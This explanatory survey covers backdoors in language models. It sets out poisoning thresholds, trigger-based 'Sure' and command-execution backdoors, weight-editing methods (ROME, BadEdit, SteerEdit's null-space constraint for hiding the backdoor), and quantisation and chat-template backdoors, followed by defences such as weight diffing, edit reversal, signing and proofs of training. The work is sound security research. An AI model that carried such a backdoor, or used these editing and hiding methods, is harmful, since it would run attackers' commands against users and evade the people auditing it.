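Models train on batches of examples and adjust their weights once per batch. The researchers varied both the share of poisoned examples in a batch and how often a poisoned batch appeared. Overall, poisoned examples made up 0.1% to 5% of the data. Attack success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and the percentage had little effect.

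Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made them less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. A hundred poisoned examples contribute to only one adjustment if they are all in one batch, but to ten if they are spread over ten batches. Poisoned web pages would probably be spread over many batches, which favours the attacker.

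To test timing, the researchers inserted fully poisoned batches at three points: about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and just before the end. In each case, the backdoor worked well after four of these batches, or about 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch. That is far more than 250. The two numbers come from different behaviours, measures and ways of spacing the poison, so 250 does not apply to every backdoor.

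Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures, so they drew no general rule. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger by the end. Fully poisoned batches had also caused the model to react to some phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped these reactions while the backdoor remained, so a backdoor planted early may be harder to find by accident.

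### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning the counts are lower. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and made little difference. A computer search for a simple formula that matched the results produced

$$
\text{ASR} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}
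$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β (beta) is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. As a share of the data, the requirement falls from 3% to 0.034%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so it is safer to rely on the weak effect of dataset size than on the exact numbers.

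The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The harmful-request backdoor needed more poisoned examples than it did in Llama. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

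Training settings had a much larger effect than dataset size. The learning rate controls how far each batch moves the weights. When the researchers lowered it to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success in GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 20 to 90. The order of the training data also mattered. In Llama, poisoned examples worked best when spread throughout the data, while those placed at the start lost most of their effect during the clean fine-tuning that followed. Those at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them, but failed when the learning rate shrank towards the end of training, as it does in many training runs.

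Poisoned examples need not contain harmful answers. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a trigger word to harmful questions and paired them with the one-word answer "Sure", then paired an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger with refusals. They tested 5 to 250 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, using Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Above about 50 poisoned examples, the models output "Sure" almost every time the trigger appeared. They often went on to answer harmful questions they had not seen in training, and the rate of harmful answers reached about 80%.

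Tan and colleagues call this a compliance-only backdoor. The models also answered some harmful questions without the trigger, at about a fifth of the triggered rate on average, so the backdoor was not perfectly hidden. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to output "Sure" but usually added nothing after it. The threshold of 50 therefore applies to the word "Sure", and whether harmful content follows depends on the model.

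Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* describes another experiment with harmless-looking data. Researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that matched Hitler's biography but did not individually identify him, and the model took on his persona. They also built what they call inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both the trigger and the planted behaviour by generalising from its training data instead of memorising them.

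### More complicated behaviour

Souly and colleagues state three main limits to their findings. They planted simple behaviours, did not put the pretrained models through realistic safety training, and tested no model above 13 billion weights. In discussing agents, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that making models produce gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data.

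In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed the first two limits with smaller models. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by writing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

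The researchers tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. They ran each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. This tends to give a higher figure than an ordinary attack success rate, so the table gives both for the largest model after all its training.

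| Trigger | Poisoned share | Approximate number of documents | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.1% | 500,000 | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.1% | 500,000 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | Not given |

The rare string almost never worked, even with ten times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed. That result comes from a single run, and an intermediate run with 0.01% poison had a slightly lower success rate, 0.8%. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective file-path trigger at low counts. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the count from that of the percentage. It does show that the figure of 250 documents cannot be used to predict how many a more demanding backdoor needs.

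The content of the documents also made a large difference. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. With the file-path trigger, these documents achieved 92.7%, while documents that showed sample conversations achieved 3.2%. The prose documents are also harder to filter out because they have no distinctive format.

In these tests, larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger and 0.1% poison, success in 32 attempts rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The middle model's results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs. By contrast, when Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, with no trigger, their larger models kept less of the bias after instruction training. Neither study used models with more than 4 billion weights,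 so the effect of size on the largest commercial models remains untested.

### Demonstrations with fewer examples

The lowest reported number of poisoned examples used to backdoor a language model is ten. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, had fine-tuned a publicly downloadable model on those examples. The model then reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. She also found larger models easier to compromise.

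The demonstration showed that someone with little money could carry out the attack, but it was not a controlled experiment. The report does not identify a trigger or give an attack success rate, a dataset size or a comparison between different numbers of poisoned examples.

The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a similar demonstration, in which fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor were enough to make a model classify any email from the author's own domain as safe.

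| Work | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, from pretraining | 250 worked, 100 failed | Controlled experiment |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German, in GPT-3.5-turbo | 50–90 for 80% success | Controlled experiment |
| Tan and colleagues | Answering "Sure" to harmful requests | About 50 | Controlled experiment |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Leaking customer data, on τ-Bench | 100 worked, 80 mostly failed | Controlled experiment |
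| *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* | Approving emails from one domain | Fewer than 100 | Demonstration |
| Paxton-Fear | Writing vulnerable code | 10 | Demonstration |

The counts of ten and 250 examples are compatible because they come from different settings. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already writes code and follows instructions, and whoever runs it can choose a high learning rate. Paxton-Fear controlled the whole process, as an attacker would before uploading a model to a hub. Someone who can only publish web pages cannot control the training settings or which pages the developer keeps.

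## Can a backdoor be planted without any training data?

An attacker who can change a model file can plant a backdoor without poisoning any training data. Researchers developed model editing to correct facts, such as who leads a country, without retraining the model. The same method can link a trigger to a planted behaviour. The attacker usually needs some sample text to calculate the change, but this text never enters the developer's dataset, so a search of the training data will not find it. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without editing the weights, by altering the model's design, its compressed form or the template that formats its input.

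### How ROME changes a fact

Much of this work builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer includes a feed-forward network with two matrices, or tables of weights. The first matrix helps produce a vector that Meng and colleagues treat as a key. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce another vector, the value. Under this interpretation, the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that includes the tower's location, Seattle.

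To find where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, the researchers gave it 1,000 factual statements and added noise to each subject's name. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward networks in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect.

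An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris has three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Run the model on the name "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random passages, and average the keys.
2. **Find the new value.** Search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its general idea of what the Space Needle is. The weights stay fixed during this search.
3. **Change W** so that the key retrieves the new value.

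The third step uses the formula

$$
\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{T}k}
$$

where Ŵ is the edited matrix, k is the key and v is the new value. C is the covariance of the keys, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, and it records which directions ordinary keys use most. The vector v − Wk is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one W currently gives. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that Ŵk equals v exactly. T turns a column of numbers into a row. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so all its rows are multiples of one another, which is what "rank-one" means.

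A two-by-two example shows the effect. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and

$$
\hat{W} =
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
+
\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. It still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), so a test that used only this input would not detect the edit. When an input partly overlaps with the key, its output changes in proportion to the overlap. For example, the original matrix sends (0.1, 1) to itself, while the edited one sends it to (0, 1.1).

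Keys in a real model have thousands of entries, which leaves room for many keys that barely overlap. The formula also uses C to steer the change away from directions that are common in ordinary text. A benchmark is therefore unlikely to reveal an edit unless one of its questions produces a key close to k.

### From facts to backdoors

In 2023 the company Mithril Security used a rank-one edit to make GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, repeat a chosen falsehood, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. Zeng, Severi and colleagues note in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) that the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The edit added no trigger, so it did not create a backdoor.

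A trigger is harder to edit into a model than a fact because its key varies with the surrounding text. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes a separate key and value for each of 15 example texts containing the trigger, a rare string such as "tq". It spreads the change over three neighbouring layers and uses the same texts without the trigger to preserve the model's normal answers. Editing GPT-2 XL this way took two minutes, while fine-tuning it on 67,349 examples, half of them poisoned, took over two hours.

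When GPT-2 XL and GPT-J classified film reviews as positive or negative, the trigger made both models answer "negative" every time. Their accuracy on reviews without the trigger changed by about 0.1 percentage points or less. After fine-tuning on the task's full set of clean examples, the trigger still worked 100% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 89% of the time in GPT-J. But these are small, old models, and a fixed label is simple to plant.

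Later attacks targeted chat models that refuse harmful requests. Making such a model begin its answer with "Sure" is often not enough, because it may still go on to refuse. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) used a method they call SteerEdit to change the model's tendency to comply instead of its first word.

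Their method starts from activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal states as it runs. To get the vector, the researchers averaged the model's internal states on harmless requests, which it answers, and subtracted the average on harmful ones, which it refuses. Ordinary steering affects every input and requires changes to the software that runs the model. SteerEdit instead builds the vector into the weights, so that only the trigger adds it. The change to the matrix, Δ (delta), has to meet two conditions:

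$$
\Delta K = \alpha Z, \qquad \Delta K_0 = 0
$$

K contains the keys the model produces when the trigger is present. Each column of Z is the steering vector, and α (alpha) sets its strength. K₀ contains the keys from clean inputs, including harmful requests without the trigger. The condition ΔK₀ = 0, called a null-space constraint, means the edit has no effect on those inputs. In the two-by-two example, the edit would satisfy this constraint if clean inputs produced only multiples of (0, 1).

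Real keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so Yin and colleagues treated the least-used directions as unused. This makes the protection approximate, and it may be weaker for inputs unlike those they sampled. They used 10,000 ordinary prompts and 256 harmful ones, but performance was stable with as few as 16 samples. The table gives the results on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that the original models nearly always refuse.

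| Model | Harmful answers with the trigger | Harmful answers without it | Original model without the trigger | Share of general performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 60.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.5% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 97.2% |

The null-space constraint keeps the backdoor hidden. Without it, the edited Llama-3 model gave harmful answers to 63.7% of requests that had no trigger and kept only 61.2% of its general performance.

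Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft planted commands in agents with a different method, Lazarus. It reuses dormant neurons, units in the last layer that the attacker could remove with little effect on the model's predictions. When the trigger appears, each edited neuron pushes the model towards one token of the planted command, so a short command needs only a few neurons. The idea came from an AI system, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, in February 2026.

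In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model from NVIDIA, the researchers edited seven of the at least 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 recorded agent sessions to fit the change. The model then predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was 51% when the edit was fitted on 23 sessions and 83.7% when it was fitted on 2,393. These rates measure predictions on recorded sessions, not how often an agent working freely would run the command. On a test of 88 terminal tasks, the original Qwen model completed 41 and the edited versions completed 37 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

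Editing a model's parameters once required an expert, but *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports that an inexpensive language model designed and made such edits from a plain-text description, and that benchmark scores barely changed.

### Finding and undoing an edit

A defender who has the original weights can subtract them from the edited ones. In the two-by-two example, this gives

$$
\hat{W} - W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
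$$

Both rows of Ŵ − W are multiples of (1, 0), which shows that the edit is rank-one and which key it targets. Subtracting this matrix from Ŵ restores W exactly, but in practice it is simpler to reload the original file.

The comparison works only if the defender has the right original and reason to trust it, which is easier when the developer has signed the release. The result is also harder to interpret when the uploader has openly fine-tuned the model, since many weights will differ for innocent reasons. Zeng and colleagues still recommend comparing such a model with the base model its uploader names. Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas their edits change a few rows and columns a lot. This difference helps less when the attacker added the backdoor through fine-tuning, because the harmful changes then look like the rest.

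Without the original, exact reversal is generally impossible. The same edit would have turned a quite different starting matrix into the same result:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 7 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\;\rightarrow\;
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The edit has overwritten the first column, and the edited matrix contains no record of the original values. A defender can only make an informed guess from the patterns that edits tend to leave.

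In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed one fact at a time in language models, then tried to identify the planted answer from the edited matrix. They put the edited matrix into the model, gave the model a fixed, meaningless input, and trained another part of it to output the planted answer. After training on 600 edited matrices, the model could output the planted answer for new ones.

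To undo an edit, the researchers used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. ROME makes the planted answer so prominent that the edit tends to be in the largest pieces. They removed those pieces and checked whether the model's next token matched the original model's.

| Model | Editing method | Planted answer identified | Pieces removed | Original answer restored |
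|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.4% | 11 | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 97.6% | 14 | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | ROME | 96.5% | 15 | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | ROME | 91.2% | 13 | 62.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 1.9% | 475 | 81% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | AlphaEdit | 2.8% | 2,162 | 64% |

The reversed Llama 3 models did about as well as the edited ones on six language tasks, so removing 15 pieces caused no obvious damage. In Qwen2.5, however, the planted answer still appeared 26% of the time.

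The tracing method almost completely failed on AlphaEdit, which uses a null-space constraint. AlphaEdit's edits are not concentrated in the largest pieces, so undoing one in Llama 3 required removing more than half of the matrix's 4,096 pieces. SteerEdit uses a similar constraint and may be just as hard to trace, but it appeared after this study.

These results also depend on knowledge that a defender may lack. The table reports the number of pieces that worked best, which the researchers could find because they knew the original answers. The tracing method needs hundreds of practice edits of a similar kind, which are easiest to make with a clean copy of the model. It recovers the planted answer but not the question that produces it. A separate classifier predicted the type of fact, such as a person's birthplace, from 30 possibilities, and was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for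 Llama 3.

A defender may first need to know whether anyone has edited the model. Youssef and colleagues found that removing the largest pieces of a weight matrix changed the model's output more if the matrix had been edited, even on text unrelated to the edit. As they removed up to 15 pieces, an edited GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations of the same passage, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. The difference was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.84 when edited and 1.36 when unedited.

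Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own edits that looks for neurons with unusually large or small weights and for other traces of the method. Without a clean copy to compare with, it caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. At those rates, if 10 of a hub's 10,000 uploads contained such an edit, the detector would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag nearly a thousand clean models. The edited models were all variants of three base models and all had the same kind of edit, so the detector may miss other kinds of edit.

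Two AI systems inspected the files, each with up to two hours per model. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but reached a verdict on almost none of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models, but also 41% of the edited ones.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) illustrates how a clean copy of a model can help detect a backdoor. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-2 by changing about 0.0002% of its 2.8 billion weights. Comparing the altered model with the original revealed a large, isolated difference, while a statistical check that did not use the original flagged only one of the two altered matrices. In a small test, his full scanner, which can work with or without an original, labelled four of five backdoored files as backdoored. It labelled no clean files as backdoored, but it labelled all 17 of them, and the fifth backdoored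 file, as suspicious.

### Backdoors in the architecture

A model's architecture, or computation graph, consists of the operations it performs and the connections between them. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues assumed that the user specifies the architecture, but an attacker who supplies it can add operations that detect the trigger.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) showed that a backdoor can be planted in an image model without training data, by designing the architecture to respond to a trigger in the picture. The backdoor survived retraining because training changes the model's weights but not its operations. According to a later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), such backdoors can survive even when the user resets all the weights and trains again on clean data.

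To find the extra operations, the defender has to compare the model's computation graph, operation by operation, with the published design it is supposed to follow, because comparing weights would not reveal them. Loading the weights into a trusted copy of that design also produces a model without any added operations. Both methods are harder to use on automatically designed architectures, which can be very complex and may have no independent version to compare them with.

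### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Quantisation rounds a model's weights to less precise numbers so that the model takes up less memory. Many different models can round to the same one. If a method rounds to whole numbers, for instance, weights of 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1. An attacker can therefore look for weights that make the model behave well before rounding but badly afterwards. The attacker uploads the unrounded model, which passes its tests, and users create the harmful version themselves when they quantise it.

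*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes a model that wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision but less than 3% after a common form of quantisation. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes translation models built for a military setting that never confused friend and foe at 16-bit precision but swapped them in up to 85% of cases after quantisation.

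*Mind the Gap* (2025) attacks the quantisation used in the popular GGUF file format and treats quantisation itself as the trigger. This stretches the usual definition, since the behaviour depends on whether the model is quantised and not on a feature of the input. Unlike in editing, the attacker typically trains the model, but does not need to poison anyone else's data. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a variant in which the attacker supplies only an adapter and the backdoor becomes active when the user quantises the trusted base model. The attacker does not need to know which quantisation settings the user will choose.

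The right comparison depends on who the attacker might be. If the suspect is the original publisher, the quantised weights will be a faithful rounding of the published ones, so checking the rounding will find nothing wrong. The defender has to run the same tests on the full-precision model and on the exact quantised version to be deployed, including any adapter, and compare their behaviour. If the suspect is someone who uploaded a quantised copy of a trusted model, the defender can instead quantise the original with the same software and settings and compare the weights.

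### Backdoors in chat templates

A chat template is a small program that comes with a model and arranges each conversation into the format the model learned in training. It runs on every request, before the text reaches the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added a rule to the template that inserts a hidden instruction at the top of the prompt whenever the user's message contains a trigger phrase. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, because the model only has to follow the inserted instruction. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack.

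Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. When the trigger was present, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, while accuracy on other questions did not measurably change. The attack also took control of agents in two benchmarks and got past every prompt-injection defence included in them. These defences inspect what users and documents add to the prompt, but here the instruction comes from the template. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the altered files.

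GGUF files are especially exposed because they contain the template as well as the weights, and volunteers produce many of the GGUF versions that people download. A volunteer could leave the weights intact and change fewer than ten lines of a template that may run to hundreds. The defender therefore needs to extract the template and compare it, line by line, with the one the model's original developer published. Replacing the altered template with the developer's version removes the backdoor completely without retraining. Hubs could do much of this checking centrally, since the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

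## What records show where data and weights came from?

Four kinds of record can show where a model came from. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion weights and publishes it as a file called model.safetensors, which a bank downloads. The table lists the records the bank might have, from weakest to strongest.

| Record | What the bank can establish | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
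| Hash | The file is the one from which someone computed the hash | An attacker may have supplied both the file and the hash |
| Signature | Someone with the developer's signing identity approved the file | The developer may have signed a backdoored model, or an attacker may have used the identity |
| Attestation | The developer states which process produced the file, and from which inputs | The statement may be false or incomplete |
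| Proof of training | These weights result from this data | The data may contain poison |

### Hashes and signatures

The bank computes a hash of the file it downloaded and compares it with the published hash. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so the comparison would reveal a change to even one weight. But developers often publish the hash next to the file, and an attacker who takes over the developer's account can replace both.

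A digital signature makes that harder. The developer signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who alters the file cannot produce a new valid signature without the private key.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a standard way to do this for models. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes how the method works:

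1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the release and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It writes the manifest in the in-toto format, a standard for statements about software, and signs it.
3. It saves the signature in a separate file, together with the information needed to check it.
4. The bank's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. One mismatch makes the check fail.

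If a private key leaks, an attacker can sign anything with it. OMS therefore also works with Sigstore, a free signing service. The developer logs in with an existing online account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that expires quickly. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, Sigstore also logs identities and signatures, and software checks this log when it verifies a file. Developers can search the log for signatures they did not make.

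A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates or configuration files, which people then change freely. If the bank's developer signed only model.safetensors, the signature would still be valid after someone added a backdoor to the chat template. Signing the whole release and checking all of it when the model runs prevents this.

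CoSAI recommends signing model weights as soon as training ends. If a developer signs them only at upload, an insider could alter them beforehand, and the signature would cover the altered version.

### How many models have signatures?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's model hub, which signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. Uploaders don't have to do anything, but anyone who hijacks an account also gets valid signatures. Automatic signing would not have stopped an attacker with the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found in July 2026, though the signing log would have recorded when each signature was made.

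Signed commits (saved sets of changes to a repository) were extremely rare on Hugging Face when researchers last measured them. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) examined 2.02 million commits made there in 2023. About 1,240 had signatures, and Hugging Face's check accepted only 296 of those, or roughly one in 6,800 of all the commits examined. The researchers could not find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' public keys. An earlier count, in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories.

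Even a valid commit signature proves less than an OMS signature, because it covers only one set of changes. The same repository can contain unsigned changes from someone else.

These counts predate OMS, so the current signing rate may be higher. Comparison with other registries suggests that requiring signatures would raise it. On Maven Central, a registry of Java packages that requires signatures, 97.1% of files had one, compared with 1.0% on Docker Hub and 0.2% on PyPI, which did not require them. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no increase in signing after well-known attacks or new government advice.

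### Attestations and bills of materials

An attestation records that a certain process produced model.safetensors from certain inputs, which the bank can't learn from a signature on the file. It might include the hash of the weights, the version of the training code, and the hashes of the datasets and the base model. If a hub later withdraws one of those datasets, the bank can search its attestations for that dataset's hash and find every affected model.

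For ordinary software, a scale called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) rates how far to trust a record of how the software was built. Build Level 1 requires only that the record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build, so that a compromised project cannot easily forge its own record.

Provenance tools for models are less advanced. OpenSSF's signing library so far signs only a model's files, and CoSAI describes signed statements about the model's origins as a planned addition. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers lack an efficient way to link attestations about training data to the models derived from it. Each fine-tuning run, adapter or merge creates a new file, and if the record for any of these is missing, the model's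 history can't be fully traced.

CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends that developers record each data source's version and origin, hashes, token counts, every processing step, and the proportions in which sources were mixed. Processing and mixing determine how often the model saw a poisoned page. Under the Olmo 3 filtering rule described earlier, a page could appear seven times or not at all.

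The bank still has to trust whoever made the attestation, but special hardware can reduce that dependence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that signs a statement of which program it ran on which inputs. A research system called Atlas uses one to record the steps in a model's development. The signed statement doesn't show whether the training program is malicious, so someone still has to inspect the program.

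A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. The two main software formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much of such an inventory an automatic generator could fill in from the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each.

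| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to source code or another versioned repository | 58.7% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, which overstates how complete the pages are. The generator can always fill in basic fields such as the name, so even the lowest score was 46.6. Some fields were empty for every model, perhaps partly because the generator can't extract them.

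The important figure for tracing is the 39.4% that name a dataset. But a name does not identify the version, and a dataset can change after a developer downloads it. The researchers also generated these inventories from public pages, and the publishers had not signed or checked them.

### Checking a converted copy

The bank may run a quantised GGUF version that a volunteer made instead of model.safetensors. The developer's signature does not cover this file, since quantisation changes the bytes. The volunteer can sign it, but that only shows who made it. To confirm that the file came from the original, someone has to repeat the quantisation and compare hashes.

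*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether outsiders could do this for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no model weights. None of the other 198 met the paper's standard for independent checking, because none recorded the quantisation program's full build environment (compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings). The GGUF format has no field for this information. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198.

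The build environment matters because it can affect rounding. Some programs calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The difference is tiny, but it can change the scale the quantiser uses for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores. When Liu and Tsai switched off the one-step calculation, two quite different computers produced identical files in all four formats tested. The model's perplexity changed by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from zero.

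The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed more than most. Using only the information on the model pages, they could reproduce one. After they added the precision used for each table of weights and the right arithmetic setting, seven of the eight reproductions matched the published files exactly on an Intel-type processor. The eighth file came from an older version of the software, and they never found the settings that produced it.

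Some publishers also use a calibration file that records which weights matter most on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, small differences from the original changed 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights. The publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself, with a hash.

If copies made honestly can differ, a checker has to tolerate some differences, and tampering within that tolerance can go undetected. In these tests, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the stored weights at random without being detected, and a carefully targeted edit also passed the statistical test. Exact reproduction removes the need for this tolerance, but it cannot reveal whether the publisher designed the original weights to misbehave after quantisation.

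### Proofs of training

An attestation that model.safetensors came from a particular dataset could be a lie. A proof of training would let the bank, or an auditor acting for it, check the claim by either repeating parts of the training or verifying a mathematical proof.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checking a developer's account of training by repeating parts of it. The developer (the "prover") saves copies of the weights throughout training. It publishes hashes of these copies, the training data, the code and the random seed, which fixes the order of the data, so it cannot change them later. The auditor (the "verifier") then picks some stretches of training, reruns each from the weights saved at its start, and checks that the stated data leads to the weights saved at its end.

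Repeating all the training would take as much computation as the original run, so the protocol adds a test that takes less. Models do unusually well on text they have just trained on, and this advantage fades. The verifier can measure it on the saved copies without any training. If the model shows no advantage on a batch the prover says it was just trained on, the prover probably left that batch out. The experiments used models far smaller than today's largest, including GPT-2 with 124 million weights.

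The memory test can only examine data that the prover has listed. A secretly added document is not on the list, so the verifier has to find it by repeating the right stretch of training. If the prover divided training into N stretches and cheated in m of them, a verifier who repeats n stretches chosen at random misses the cheating with a probability of about

$$
P(\text{miss}) \approx \left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^{n}
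$$

If there are N = 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 50 of them, the check takes 5% of the original computation. The verifier almost always catches cheating in 100 stretches, but misses cheating in ten stretches 61% of the time and cheating in one stretch 95% of the time. Liu and Tsai show that the number of spot checks needed for a given chance of detection generally grows in proportion to N/m, where m is the number of stretches with cheating.

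A backdoor can fit in one stretch of training. If the training run for the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study were divided into 1,000 equal stretches, each would contain 260 million tokens, and 250 poisoned documents would make up only 0.16% of one. They scattered their documents over the whole run, so a backdoor might be weaker if all the documents were in one stretch. Repeating training on different hardware also rarely gives exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to accept small differences and could miss a small addition even in a stretch it repeats.

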